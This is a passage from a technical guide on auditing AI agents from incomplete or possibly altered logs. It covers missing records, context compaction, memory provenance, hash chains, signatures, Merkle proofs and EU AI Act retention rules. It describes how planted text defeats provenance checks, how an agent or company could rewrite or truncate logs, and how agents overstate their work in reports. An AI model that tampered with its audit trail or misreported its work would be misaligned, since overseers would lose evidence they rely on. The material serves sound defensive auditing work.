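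For an agent's log, that certainty depends on six conditions:

1. The log covers this type of event.
2. The recorder was working for the whole period.
3. The action had no route around the recorder.
4. No entry disappeared afterwards, so the sequence numbers have no holes and the counts balance.
5. The auditor searched the right period under the right field names.
6. Nobody altered the log.

OpenAI's audit log failed the second condition for about three months. The example's four-slot buffer fails the fourth condition for events 1 to 4 but meets it for later events. The hold, the approval and the sending are numbered 5, 6 and 7, so an auditor can conclude that no other event of a type the harness records happened between them. If the harness records withdrawn approvals, for instance, nobody withdrew this one before the email was sent.

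Often the conditions hold only approximately, and then silence changes the odds without settling the matter. Let c be the chance that the log would contain the event if it had happened. If the log never contains invented events, then

```
odds that it happened, given silence = odds beforehand × (1 − c)
```

Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a 20% chance of an earlier refusal, then finds none in the log. If the log captures 99% of refusals, that chance falls to about 0.25%. If it captures half of them, the chance is still 11%, and if it has no place to record them, the chance remains 20%.

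The company can estimate c by triggering test events, such as deliberate refusals, and checking whether they appear in the log. The estimate will be too high if the same cause produces both the event and the gap in the log. For example, a full disk may lose the entries that would explain the failure, and an attacker who bypasses the rule engine may also bypass the log.

A checker that treats a missing record as proof that an event didn't happen can flag harmless runs. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, and applied five general rules, each requiring an earlier approval for some type of risky action. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks. They also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs (36 of 123), because the recordings lacked approvals.

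The rate for harmless runs was 79.2% in the banking tasks and 11.1% in the travel tasks. This gap reflects how often the tasks involve moving money and does not measure how often anyone skipped an approval. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have produced the same verdicts.

Counting unknown conditions as false can also make a run that broke a rule look compliant. *Learning Attribute-Based and Relationship-Based Access Control Policies with Unknown Values* (2020) points out that this is unsafe because the negation of an unknown condition then counts as true. In the mail example, "the engine refused an earlier draft" would count as false, so any duty that depends on a refusal would seem not to apply.

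### What the four surviving events can decide

With full entries for events 5 to 8 and the summary counters from the previous section, an auditor could reach these verdicts:

| Rule | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sending needs approval | Comply | Event 7 points to event 6, and both refer to draft 2 |
| Nobody may approve their own request | Comply | Event 7 repeats the requester (staff-117) and the approver (staff-042) |
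| At most three attempts to send per run | Comply | The counter shows two calls to the mail tool |
| The agent may read only the recipient's file | Undecidable | The counter shows one query, but not whose file it was |
| The approver must be told of an earlier refusal | Undecidable | No surviving entry shows what the approver knew |

The user's request (event 2) is gone, but we can still check the rule about approving one's own request because the harness copied the requester's identity into event 7. Repeating a few fields in every entry takes little space and protects against this kind of loss.

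The approval verdict still holds if someone later finds the missing events. Garg and colleagues prove that if a log settles whether a rule holds, adding information to the log can't reverse the answer. An earlier refusal might make the approval look careless, but it can't undo the approval. The proof assumes that the existing entries are correct, so it doesn't cover a forged approval.

A single entry in a partial log can prove that the agent did something forbidden, or that someone did something required. To prove that the agent never did something forbidden, the auditor needs a complete record. In this example, the four surviving events establish that this email had approval, but they don't rule out another email during the missing events 1 to 4. The counters do rule it out, because they show two attempts to send, one refused and one held.

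The counters also show that the rule about telling the approver applied. They record one refusal, and since none of the surviving events is a refusal, it must have come before them and therefore before the approval. Even the complete eight-event log wouldn't show whether anyone followed the rule, because the approval entry has no field for what else was on the approver's screen. The company would have to add one, such as "shown to approver: draft 2, refusal of draft 1".

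In Garg and colleagues' method, a program checks everything it can decide from the log and returns the rest as a shorter rule, which the auditor checks again when more information arrives. They tested it on the 84 clauses of the US health privacy rule that govern the transmission of patient data. By their estimate, a program could decide every condition in 17 clauses and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. The remaining conditions include matters of judgment, such as whether a hospital believed that a death was suspicious.

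The only remaining question about the mail run is one to ask staff-042, namely whether they knew about the refusal. An answer given after a complaint is weaker evidence than a log entry made at the time, so the audit report should label the answer as testimony.

*Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs* (Chesani, De Masellis and colleagues, 2016) proposes the terms "strong compliance" and "conditional compliance" for judging business processes from incomplete logs. A conditional verdict suits the mail run, which complied if the approver knew of the refusal. This is more useful to a reader than "undecidable" because it shows which fact is missing.

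### Losses inside the agent

The gaps described so far could occur in any software. An agent can also lose information that its log still contains, because the harness keeps changing what the model sees. Even a complete log can therefore mislead readers about what the model knew when it acted.

A log may contain more of a tool's output than the model received. If a customer's file is long, for example, the harness may pass only the beginning to the model. Suppose the file ends with the note "do not email this customer." An auditor who reads the full file in the log might conclude that the agent ignored the note, although the model never received it. The entry for a tool result should therefore show which part of the output the harness passed to the model.

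Summaries of earlier turns cause more damage. In an experiment reported in *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), users gave an email agent instructions such as not to delete anything until they had confirmed. The agent never deleted emails without approval before the harness summarized the conversation, but it did so in 30 of 100 sessions afterwards.

A log of only the user's messages and the agent's actions would show an instruction and a violation, so the model would seem to be at fault. If the log also included the summary, it would show that the harness had removed the instruction before the violation, which calls for a different repair. The researchers' repair extracts such instructions, stores them separately and attaches them to every summary. It preserved more than 90% of them, compared with the average of 17% mentioned in the first section.

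Shortening the input without rewriting it may be safer. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of coding agents in which replacing old tool outputs with placeholders solved as many tasks as having a model summarize them, at lower cost. Placeholders also suit an auditor better because they show where something was removed, which a fluent summary does not.

When an agent uses a memory saved in an earlier run, the log of the later run doesn't show where the information came from. An agent might save "this customer's spouse may receive statements" in March and send an email based on it in September. The original note may have said that an unidentified caller claimed this. Shah and Kathrotia call the loss of such qualifications "authority collapse", and cite tests in which it occurred in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. To trace the September email, the auditor needs a link from the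 memory to the run that created it. The company therefore has to keep that run's log for as long as the memory exists, even if its normal retention period is shorter.

When an agent delegates work and the sub-agent's log is missing, the parent's log still contains the task and the answer, but not how the sub-agent got the answer. Agents often overstate their work in closing reports, so "I checked all the files" is not evidence that the sub-agent checked them.

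Rolling back a run leaves the gap in a log that is hardest to notice. The server that runs the model stores intermediate results for text it has already processed in a KV cache. If the harness deletes some turns but the server keeps their cached results, the deleted text can still affect the next answer. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which this changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the deleted text was absent from the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case, but a transcript of everything the harness sent would not have revealed the cause.

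### Recording what passes between stores

Shah and Kathrotia's remedy is to log the points at which information moves. They distinguish four stores: the model's current input (including the server's cache), the full history of the session, the outside environment, and the memory that persists across runs. The harness writes a record for each of eight kinds of transfer:

| Transfer | What can go wrong | What the record adds |
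|---|---|---|
| Observation: a tool's output enters the input | Hidden instructions come with it | Source and trust level of each piece |
| Context assembly: the harness loads rules, tool descriptions and memories | Nothing enforces the written rules | Fingerprints of the files, and which rules a control enforces |
| Compaction: a summary replaces old turns | A user's instruction disappears | The instructions kept and dropped |
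| Memory write | The agent stores unchecked content | Source, and the result of any check |
| Consolidation: the harness merges memories | A claim loses the limits on its use | Sources, authority and withdrawn entries |
| Action | An effect nobody authorized | The approval, and how many times the agent has used it |
| Rollback | Deleted content stays active | Identifiers linking the restored state to the server's cache |
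| Delegation | The sub-agent gets too much power | Task, permissions and returned result |

Each record identifies the pieces of text that went in and came out, so an auditor can trace a sentence from a web page through a summary into memory and then to a later action. The audit log stores mostly fingerprints and labels, and the full text goes into a store with restricted access.

The source labels have to come from the harness, because an attacker can write a false source into the text. Kekatos and colleagues tested a check that looked for a payee's origin in the recorded run. A single planted line defeated it in 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Linking each origin to the lookup that produced it stopped the attack without reducing detection or adding false alarms.

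Shah and Kathrotia evaluated their design on the 240 runs described in the first section. The 120 faulty runs contained six kinds of fault, 20 of each:

- injected instructions with a faked source
- user constraints lost in a summary
- memories that lost their limits
- an approval reused after a rollback
- a rollback that left the cache in place
- a sub-agent that exceeded its permissions or passed on untrusted data

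Besides detecting a fault, an auditor wants to find the step that caused it. The new records identified the exact step in 98.3% of faulty runs, a log of tool calls in 16.7% and standard tracing spans in 10.8%. Shah and Kathrotia then removed groups of fields to see which ones mattered:

| Fields removed | Exact step found | Runs lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 0 |
| Links between pieces of text | 48.3% | 60 |
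| Approvals and cache identifiers | 65.0% | 40 |
| Comparisons before and after a rewrite | 83.3% | 18 |

The last column follows from the percentages. The losses are close to the size of three, two and one of the six groups of 20 runs, so each set of fields probably helps identify particular kinds of fault. If so, the table shows what each field is for, but the percentages would be quite different in a company where, for example, nine out of ten failures came from bad summaries.

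Simple comparisons that need no model found 91.7% of the faults. They missed only summaries in which paraphrasing removed a constraint without dropping any name or number that a program could look for. Catching those requires a second model, which costs more and might be misled by hostile text. It is still unknown how well such a check works on real failures.

The simple checks take little time and storage. The median time was 82 microseconds for a summary and at most 22 for any other transfer, and a thousand records take about half a megabyte. Shah and Kathrotia have not yet tested their software on production systems. The design also has two gaps. An agent can act through a channel that the harness doesn't log, and many commercial providers don't reveal the state of their cache, so the harness can only record it as unknown.

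### Recovering authorship from the text alone

Sometimes there is no log, only the finished text. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for systems in which several agents each write part of a document. The method, called implicit execution tracing, marks the text as the agents write it.

A language model chooses each token from a list of candidates with different probabilities. Under this method, each agent has a secret key that slightly raises the probability of some tokens and lowers that of others. Which tokens are raised or lowered also depends on the preceding text, so the agent doesn't overuse the same words. A reader shouldn't notice these marks, and they did not significantly change the models' accuracy in tests on arithmetic and school mathematics.

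An auditor needs a registry of the keys. For each position in the text, a program calculates how well the next 64 tokens fit each agent's pattern:

```
score(position, agent) = average fit of the next 64 tokens
                         to that agent's pattern
```

The program tracks the lead of the best-fitting agent over the runner-up and divides the text where that lead shifts. It then assigns each segment to the agent whose pattern fits best.

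In tests with four to six agents, the program identified the right author for 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens. Two existing watermarking methods, adapted by giving each agent its own key, reached 74.4% to 84.2%, so the gain is modest. Language models asked to guess the authors from the unmarked text were right for less than a third of the tokens.

The researchers also tested whether the marks help identify the agent responsible for a failure, which is a harder task. They removed all agent names from transcripts of failed runs, used the marks to restore them, and asked a language model which agent had caused the failure. The model was right in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, depending on how they phrased the question. It was right in 0% to 4.2% of cases without the marks, and in 33% to 54% with the original names in place.

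The baseline is low partly because removing the names gave every agent the same label, which left the model almost no way to name the right one. A random guess among four named agents would be right 25% of the time, so the restored names would be little help to an investigator in a small team. They would be more useful in a system with dozens of agents.

The marks survive some editing. Replacing personal data with placeholders had little effect on accuracy. Translating the text into Chinese and back lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points, as did replacing a tenth of the segments with unmarked text. Nian, Cao and colleagues did not test deliberate removal or forgery. The method also assumes that every agent's operator cooperates and adds the marks from the start, so it can't help with text that agents wrote without them.

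Even perfect marks would not show whether a run followed its rules. Suppose two agents had written the email in the example, one summarizing the account and the other adding the greeting. The marks could show which agent wrote each part, but not the refusal or the approval, because neither left any words in the email. *Auditable Agents*, by Nian and colleagues, also says that such recovery can't check whether policies were followed.

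Identifying the agent that wrote the account number also doesn't establish which agent was responsible for its appearing in the email. The writer may have copied it from another agent that should never have passed it on. The method may not identify the writer reliably either, because the number is only eight characters long and the program averages over 64 tokens. An agent copying a number also has almost no choice of tokens, which leaves little room for a mark in the part of the email that the customer complained about.

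## How to show that a log was not altered

The verdicts in the previous section depend on nobody having altered the surviving entries. The customer has little reason to believe that, because the company that sent the email also keeps the log. A company can protect its log by using append-only storage, a hash chain, signatures and a Merkle tree, and by giving the latest hash to an independent party. Most of these measures make the log tamper-evident, meaning that someone who checks it later can detect a change, but they don't prevent the change.

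### Append-only storage and hash chains

Append-only storage accepts new entries but does not allow old ones to be changed or deleted. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) suggests either a managed database with write-once rules or a file to which programs only add lines. The file is much weaker because an administrator can change it in a text editor. Microsoft's *ADR-0017* gives the risk of silent changes to traditional append-only log files as a reason the Agent Governance Toolkit uses a hash chain. The database is better, as long as nobody at the company can turn off its write-once rules.

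The cryptographic fingerprints in the earlier sections are also called hashes. Both designs calculate them with SHA-256, which produces 64 hexadecimal characters. Changing one character of a text gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. In the chain that Ojewale and colleagues built, each hash covers the entry and the hash before it:

```
h(0) = "GENESIS"
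h(i) = SHA-256( entry i + h(i-1) )
```

Each hash therefore depends on all earlier entries. With made-up hashes, shortened to four characters, the example run looks like this:

| Event | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | GENESIS | 3fa1 |
| 2 (request) | 3fa1 | b07c |
| 3 (query) | b07c | 92de |
| 4 (refusal) | 92de | 5e18 |
| 5 (held attempt) | 5e18 | c4a9 |
| 6 (approval) | c4a9 | 0d73 |
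| 7 (sending) | 0d73 | e6b2 |
| 8 (end) | e6b2 | 71f5 |

Suppose someone wants to hide the refusal and changes "deny" to "allow" in event 4. The new text has the hash a83c. How far the forger has to go depends on what the auditor checks:

| What the forger changes | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| The text of event 4 | The text gives a83c, but the entry contains 5e18 |
| Also the hash of event 4 | Event 5 still contains 5e18 as the previous hash |
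| Also the previous hash in event 5 | Event 5 no longer gives c4a9 |
| Also every later hash, up to event 8 | A valid chain that ends in 2b90 instead of 71f5 |

After the last step, only someone who already knows that the chain ended in 71f5 can detect the change. A forger can also make the change quickly, because Microsoft's specification requires a program to compute each hash in under 100 microseconds. At that speed, replacing the five hashes takes less than half a millisecond, and replacing a million takes less than two minutes.

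The chain also reveals a deletion from the middle. Without event 4, event 5 would follow an entry with the hash 92de but would still list 5e18 as the previous hash. The verifier by Ojewale and colleagues reports the position of the first mismatch. An auditor should keep checking after that point, because a half-written line from an old crash could otherwise hide later tampering.

### Signatures

Anyone can compute a hash, but only someone with the right key can sign one. The writer signs each hash with a private key, and an auditor checks the signature with the matching public key:

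```
s(i) = Sign( private key, h(i) )
valid if Verify( public key, h(i), s(i) ) succeeds
```

To hide the refusal now, the forger needs the private key to sign the new hashes of events 4 to 8. The auditor can use the public key to check signatures but not to create them.

The file store in Microsoft's *Tutorial 04 — Audit Logging & Compliance* uses a different method, HMAC, which calculates a code from each entry and a secret key. The same key creates and checks the codes, so an auditor who can check an entry could also forge one. In the tutorial, the program that writes the log also supplies the key, so whoever controls that program can rewrite the whole log. Microsoft promises "non-repudiation" in its specification, meaning that the writer can't later deny having made an entry. An HMAC can't provide this, and the specification's audit entry has no field for a signature.

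A writer can limit the damage from a stolen HMAC key by replacing the key after each entry:

```
k(i+1) = SHA-256( k(i) ), then delete k(i)
```

An intruder who breaks in just after event 6 finds k(7). The intruder can't calculate k(4) from it, and so can't create a valid code for a false event 4. An auditor who received k(1) at the start can calculate all the keys and check all the codes. This protects the log from an intruder but not from the company, which could have kept a copy of k(1).

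If a company's signing key is stolen, re-signing all its old entries with a new key would require trusting the company's current copy of those entries, which the signatures were supposed to make unnecessary. Sato's *GAR for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) required re-signing for records already committed to the log, but a later revision removed that requirement.

Hardware can protect a signing key better than software can. Microsoft's *AGT Conformance* defines three levels for products based on the toolkit. At the middle level, the agent's signing key never leaves the agent's process. That keeps the key off other machines, but an attacker who takes over the process can use it. The highest level requires the key to stay sealed in hardware, and is for cases where a regulator or business partner can't trust the operator. Even then, a compromised program could use the hardware to sign a false entry.

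### Proving one entry with a Merkle tree

To check a chain, an auditor needs all of its entries, and the company may not want to show this customer entries about other customers. With a Merkle tree, it can prove that one entry is in the log without revealing the rest. A program combines the entries' hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single hash, the root, is left:

```
                      root
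               /              \
          h1234                h5678
         /     \              /     \
      h12       h34        h56       h78
     /  \      /  \       /  \      /  \
    h1  h2    h3  h4     h5  h6    h7  h8

parent = SHA-256( left child + right child )
```

To prove that event 7 is in the log, the company hands over the entry and three sibling hashes: h8, h56 and h1234. The auditor then calculates:

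```
h7     = SHA-256( event 7, including its previous hash )
h78    = SHA-256( h7 + h8 )
h5678  = SHA-256( h56 + h78 )
root   = SHA-256( h1234 + h5678 )
```

If the result equals the root that the company published earlier, event 7 was in the log at that time, with exactly this text. The proof needs one hash per level of the tree, so three hashes for eight entries and 20 for a million.

The auditor has to calculate h7 from the entry itself. In Microsoft's tutorial, an outside auditor receives the entry's hash instead, which proves that the hash is in the tree but not which text it belongs to. The toolkit also returns each proof with the current root and a field that reads "verified". These come from the company's own software, so they prove little unless the auditor already has the root from another source.

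Proving that event 7 is in the log doesn't show that the log contains no second email. But an auditor can use roots from two different times to check that nobody rewrote the earlier part. If the company published the root after event 4, that root was h1234. Once the log has eight entries, the auditor needs only h5678 to check that

```
new root = SHA-256( old root + h5678 )
```

If it is, the refusal is still in the log, unchanged. Other log lengths may need a few more hashes. Microsoft's specification defines only proofs for single entries, so an auditor of the toolkit's log would need all the entry hashes for this check.

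The details of the calculation have to be exact, or an honest log will appear altered. Another draft by Sato resolved three ambiguities that independent testers found at an IETF hackathon. One was whether to combine two hashes as raw bytes or as hexadecimal text, which gives different roots for the same log. Microsoft's specification stores hashes as text but doesn't specify which form to use when combining them, or how to handle an odd number of entries. If a program pairs event 7 with a copy of itself, a seven-entry log has the same root as a log that lists event 7 twice. Publishing the number of entries with the root would distinguish the two logs.

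### Giving the latest hash to someone outside

If the company deletes events 7 and 8, the six remaining entries still form a valid chain that ends with an approval, as if nobody had sent the email yet. The missing end marker would look suspicious, but if several runs share a log, the company could delete everything after the end marker of an earlier run. That would remove the whole example run without leaving a gap in the sequence numbers.

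Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain can confirm that nobody altered or truncated the trail. Replaying can rule out truncation only if the auditor knows the latest hash or the number of entries from another source. They mention outside timestamping services as an option, but their sample verifier checks only the log file.

A copy of the latest hash kept outside the company also makes a complete rewrite of the log detectable. Microsoft acknowledges that its chain doesn't protect against complete replacement without such a copy. It had rejected blockchains because they were too slow and too complex to operate. Those are good reasons not to make agents wait for a blockchain before each decision, but a company can email a hash to its auditor every hour without delaying any agent. Each hash is 32 bytes, so a year of hourly hashes takes about 280 kilobytes.

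Microsoft's specification includes a commitment engine for keeping outside copies of the latest hash. In version 1.0, the engine stores the hash only locally, and the function that should send it elsewhere only marks the record as "local". To verify a log, the engine compares two values on the company's machines, and a forger could change both. The engine also covers only the chain of file changes, so even a working version would not protect the entry for the email.

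The company can rewrite an entry undetected until it next publishes a hash. In the example, the agent sent the email just after two o'clock on a Monday, and the customer complained on Tuesday. If the company publishes a hash every hour, the entries up to and including the email are fixed by three o'clock on Monday, before anyone knows about the complaint. If it publishes every Friday, it has three days after the complaint to remove the refusal from the log. The company should therefore publish a hash before it is likely to learn of a problem, ideally straight after every refusal or approval.

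The email could also include the latest hash. The hash of event 6 covers the request, the refusal and the approval, so the customer and the mail provider would each hold evidence of those entries without being able to read them.

A dishonest company could keep two versions of the log and give a different hash to each recipient. The recipients would notice only if they compared hashes. A public log avoids this if everyone sees the same list. Microsoft's conformance page describes a separate format, TRACE, that combines the policy version, a measurement of the hardware and the transcript of tool calls in one signed record. It uses a public append-only log as the outside copy, which is a much better basis for an audit than the local copy in the specification.

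### Missing events and false entries

A hash chain stays intact even if the harness omits an event (see the section on counters), so none of the measures above would reveal a refusal that the harness never logged.

An entry can also be false from the moment the harness writes it. If the harness records "approved by staff-042" when nobody approved the email, the chain preserves the false statement, and a signature proves only that the holder of the key signed it. An early outside copy makes this kind of falsification harder, because it fixes the entry before anyone knows what the customer will complain about or what the mail provider's log will show. Either may later contradict the entry.

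### Which fields the hash covers

A hash protects only the text that went into it. Microsoft's specification lists exactly nine fields for the hash of an Agent Mesh audit entry:

| The hash covers | The hash omits |
|---|---|
| Entry identifier | Policy decision |
| Time of the event | Matched rule |
| Type of event | Policy version |
| Agent | Approver |
| Action | Fingerprint of the arguments |
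| Resource | Times of authorization and completion |
| Additional data | Target agent |
| Outcome | Session and trace identifiers |
| Previous hash | Details of the machine and environment |

Someone could therefore change the matched rule in event 4 from mail-04 to mail-02, or replace the approver's name in event 6, and the chain would still pass every check. The Merkle tree has the same weakness because it uses these hashes as its leaves. A valid proof for event 4 would show that the entry existed, but not which rule caused the refusal.

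If a forger changed the policy decision in event 4 to "allow", the outcome field might still read "denied". The hash covers the outcome, so an auditor would see the contradiction. No other field would reveal a change to the matched rule or the policy version, and an auditor needs both to work out whether the refusal was correct.

Microsoft warns auditors not to rely on five of the optional fields to detect tampering: the arguments' fingerprint, the approver, the policy version and the two times. It plans to have the chain cover them in version 1.1. Neither the warning nor the plan includes the policy decision or the matched rule. As announced, version 1.1 would still let someone change the matched rule without breaking the chain, although the specification requires that any modification of an old entry be detectable.

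In June 2026, Microsoft's conformance page still referred to version 1.0 of each specification, but the software has higher version numbers. PyPI's *recent updates for agent-governance-toolkit-integrations* (2026) lists version 4.0.0 of one of the toolkit's packages, from May 29. The code may therefore protect more than the specification requires. A developer can test this by changing the matched rule in a stored test entry and running the integrity check. If the check still passes, the hash doesn't cover the matched rule, and the company can copy the rule, the decision and the policy version into the additional data field, which the hash does cover.

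Extending the hash to cover more fields would make old entries fail a check that uses the new list. Microsoft therefore plans to use a version marker that specifies which fields to include. A company designing a new format should avoid this problem by hashing the whole entry except the hash and signature.

### A chain for the life of a model

Ojewale and colleagues use their chain to record a model's history, from pretraining data and the choice of a base model to fine-tuning, deployment and monitoring. In one of their scenarios, a bank's assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and the bank's investigators need to know which version of the model was in use, who approved it, and which prompt template it used. In many companies, this information is spread across experiment trackers, configuration files and emails.

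The Python library collects the records in one file. A small addition to the training program records events such as when fine-tuning starts or a checkpoint is saved. Another component records a hash of each request to the deployed model and of each response, along with the delay. People can use the command line to enter approvals, waivers of requirements and formal statements about matters such as licensing. These entries go into the same chain as the technical events, so an auditor can check whether an approval came before a deployment.

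For the mail company, such a trail could show who had approved the model and prompt version named in event 1, and after which tests. But the trail's common fields identify a model, a dataset and a deployment, not a run. The library's log of requests and responses would not show that the agent queried a customer's file or that the rule engine refused an email, unless a developer added those events. The company needs both the trail and a log of the run, and the run's log should contain the deployment identifier so that an auditor can connect them.

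Ojewale and colleagues point out that a trail establishes the order of events but not their causes. If complaints increased after a prompt change, for instance, investigators would still have to find out whether the change caused the increase. The library shows that the design is feasible. The researchers acknowledge that field studies are still needed to test whether auditors would use such trails and whether companies would behave differently because of them.

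The design also lets companies share evidence without sharing whole logs. A model provider can publish a signed reference to a log entry, with a few fields that are safe to disclose and the hashes of the entry's files. The mail company can then record which model version it received, and an auditor can compare the two companies' records.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

If the agent can edit the log and use its key, it can replace the whole chain, whether on its own initiative or because an attacker has planted instructions in a customer's file. Microsoft's specification forbids agents to write directly to audit storage. How well a company can follow that rule depends on where the log writer runs:

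| Set-up | Position of the log writer | Microsoft's recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded | In the same process as the agent | Development and testing |
| Sidecar | In a separate container beside the agent | Systems that run in containers |
| Centralized | In a separate service for many agents | Production systems with several agents |

The embedded set-up is unsuitable for an audit record. Microsoft requires file permissions that let only the log's owner read and write it. But if the agent can run shell commands under the owner's account, those commands can also change the log. The log writer needs at least its own account, and preferably its own machine, with a connection that accepts only new entries. The central service's interface is suitable in this respect because it has no command for changing or deleting an entry.

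An agent could still send the central service a false entry. Each request names the agent it concerns, but the specification doesn't require the service to check that name against the sender's credentials. The service should make this check. It should also accept approval entries only from the system in which staff approve emails, so that a compromised harness can't report an approval that never took place.

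The recorder's own code needs similar protection. Microsoft's toolkit can calculate hashes of its source files and of important functions, including the one that adds log entries, and later compare them with a saved list. But the tutorial's sample for automatic checks creates the list and checks the code against it in the same job. If someone had already altered the recorder, the list would contain the altered code's hashes and the check would pass. The list should come from a trusted release, and nobody who can change the recorder should be able to change the list.

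### Why two independent records are better than one signed record

Nian and colleagues put digital signatures at the top of their scale for the integrity of evidence. Signatures are useful, but the scale doesn't cover who holds the key. If the mail company controls both the log and the key, it can delete event 7, sign the new chain and present a record that passes every test. An ordinary, unsigned entry in the mail provider's log would reveal the deletion, because the company can't edit that log.

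To hide the email from an auditor who has both records, the company would have to break into the provider's system or persuade the provider to lie. Errors are also less likely to go unnoticed. If each record has a 1% chance of being wrong about the email, and the errors are independent, both will be wrong in one of 10,000 cases, and the auditor will miss the problem only if they are wrong in the same way.

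That calculation fails if both records depend on the same source. A backup of the company's log isn't independent, nor is a log that another firm stores but the company's harness writes, because both would repeat any false entry. The provider's log is useful because the provider recorded the email when it arrived, without relying on the harness.

An auditor also needs a way to match entries in the two records. A shared hash of the action works if both parties calculate it from exactly the same text. The same email can have different hashes if one program puts the recipient before the subject and the other puts the subject first. Sato's draft therefore forbids a party to re-encode an action once an earlier party has fixed its encoding.

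No outside service sees the refusal in event 4, so the company could have another firm operate the gateway and both make and record the decision. If the company runs its own gateway, the gateway should send a hash of each refusal to an outside party within seconds. The company then couldn't remove the refusal unnoticed after the complaint, though the customer would still have to trust that the gateway had recorded it correctly.

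## Retention, privacy and legal duties

Hash chains and signatures protect only the entries a company still has. Most logs have a deletion date, so an honest company can lose its record of the refusal in event 4 by deleting on schedule. The law sets a minimum retention period for some agents' logs, though probably not for those of the agent in the example.

### What the EU AI Act requires of logs

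*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires any AI system that the Act classes as high-risk to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and monitor its operation in use.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Those logs must contain at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the article doesn't mention approvals, policy versions or tamper evidence. A company could arguably satisfy the wording with a log that doesn't show whether an email was approved before it was sent.

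Article 19 of the EU AI Act separately requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, as the appliedAI Institute explains. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A company that builds an agent for its own staff on another firm's model can be both provider and deployer. According to datenschutz notizen, a data protection blog, providers must also explain to deployers how to collect, store and interpret the logs, and must give authorities access to them.

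None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on July 27, 2026. The law firm Cooley lists the new dates:

| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in the areas listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and credit | December 2, 2027 (previously August 2, 2026) |
| Safety components of regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 (previously August 2, 2027) |
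| Systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 |

Systems on the market before the relevant date face no new obligations unless their design changes significantly. This exemption is awkward for agents because developers often change their harnesses and models. A provider relying on it would need a version history to show that the design hadn't changed significantly.

### Agents outside these duties

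The mail agent is probably not high-risk. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists the Annex III areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. The mail agent writes to customers about their accounts, which doesn't normally fall into any of these areas. That would change if it also decided who gets a loan. Most agents that write code or answer routine questions are outside these areas too.

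Some systems within a listed area are exempt, for example those that perform only a narrow procedural task. The provider assesses this itself but has to register the system in an EU database.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text, which excludes several other groups entirely:

- systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes
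- systems developed and used solely for scientific research
- testing before a system goes on the market, unless it takes place in real-world conditions
- people who use an agent for purely personal purposes

The Act also exempts many systems released under free and open-source licences, but not high-risk ones. An agent can damage an outside system during a developer's own evaluation, and the Act's logging duties may not cover that run because of the exclusion for testing.

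### The logging standards are not finished

Article 12 leaves the details to technical standards, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives their late arrival as one reason for changing the Act. Two logging standards are in preparation, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1, which refers to it. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment.

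*Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, already uses the number ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but still lists the European adoption as a final draft. The planned publication date is June 14, 2027, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2025) from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN).

CEN plans to publish prEN 18229-1, its draft *AI trustworthiness framework*, on May 30, 2027, and lists it as "Not Harmonized". A standard is harmonised once the EU cites it in its Official Journal, and a company that follows it is then presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. No company can yet rely on that presumption for logging. The planned publication date is about six months before the first duties apply, but the draft entered its comment stage more than 15 months after that stage was due. Another delay of that length would push publication to September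 2028.

Two details of CEN's draft are promising. It counts an expected change that does not occur as an event, so a missing approval could have its own entry. It also ties retention to the kind of harm. If a harm is irreversible, the provider must keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. An agent that emails sensitive data to the wrong person cannot undo the disclosure, so keeping its logs for only six months could be too short.

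The international standard will probably not give logs from different companies the same format. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, describes a December 2025 draft that covers routine operation, automated monitoring and human oversight but sets no fixed schema. It recommends long-term storage only for logs that a company needs for regulatory or legal purposes.

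Software that checks compliance can leave all of this out. The default EU AI Act controls in Microsoft's toolkit cover Article 9 on risk management and Article 13 on transparency, but not Articles 12, 19 or 26. With only these defaults, a company could score 100 for the Act without any check that it keeps logs.

### What remains after 100 days

Retention periods differ between the parties that hold pieces of the same run. Suppose that the customer notices the disclosure 100 days after the email, on December 23, 2026. The periods below are made up for the example, because the real ones depend on contracts and settings:

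| Record | Kept for | On day 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider's copy of prompts and replies | 30 days | Gone |
| Full text in the company's debugging store | 30 days | Gone |
| Harness's log of the run | 90 days | Gone for ten days |
| Rule engine's records, without the text | 180 days | The refusal and the hold |
| Mail provider's log | 180 days | The sending |
| Summary counters | 2 years | One refusal, one hold, one approval |
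| Customer's copy of the email | Up to the customer | Full text of the second draft |

The investigator can still read the email and see that the engine refused an earlier draft under mail-04. That draft and the customer data the agent had read are gone. The counters show that someone approved the email but not who, so the investigator can no longer check whether the approval followed the rule "nobody may approve their own request".

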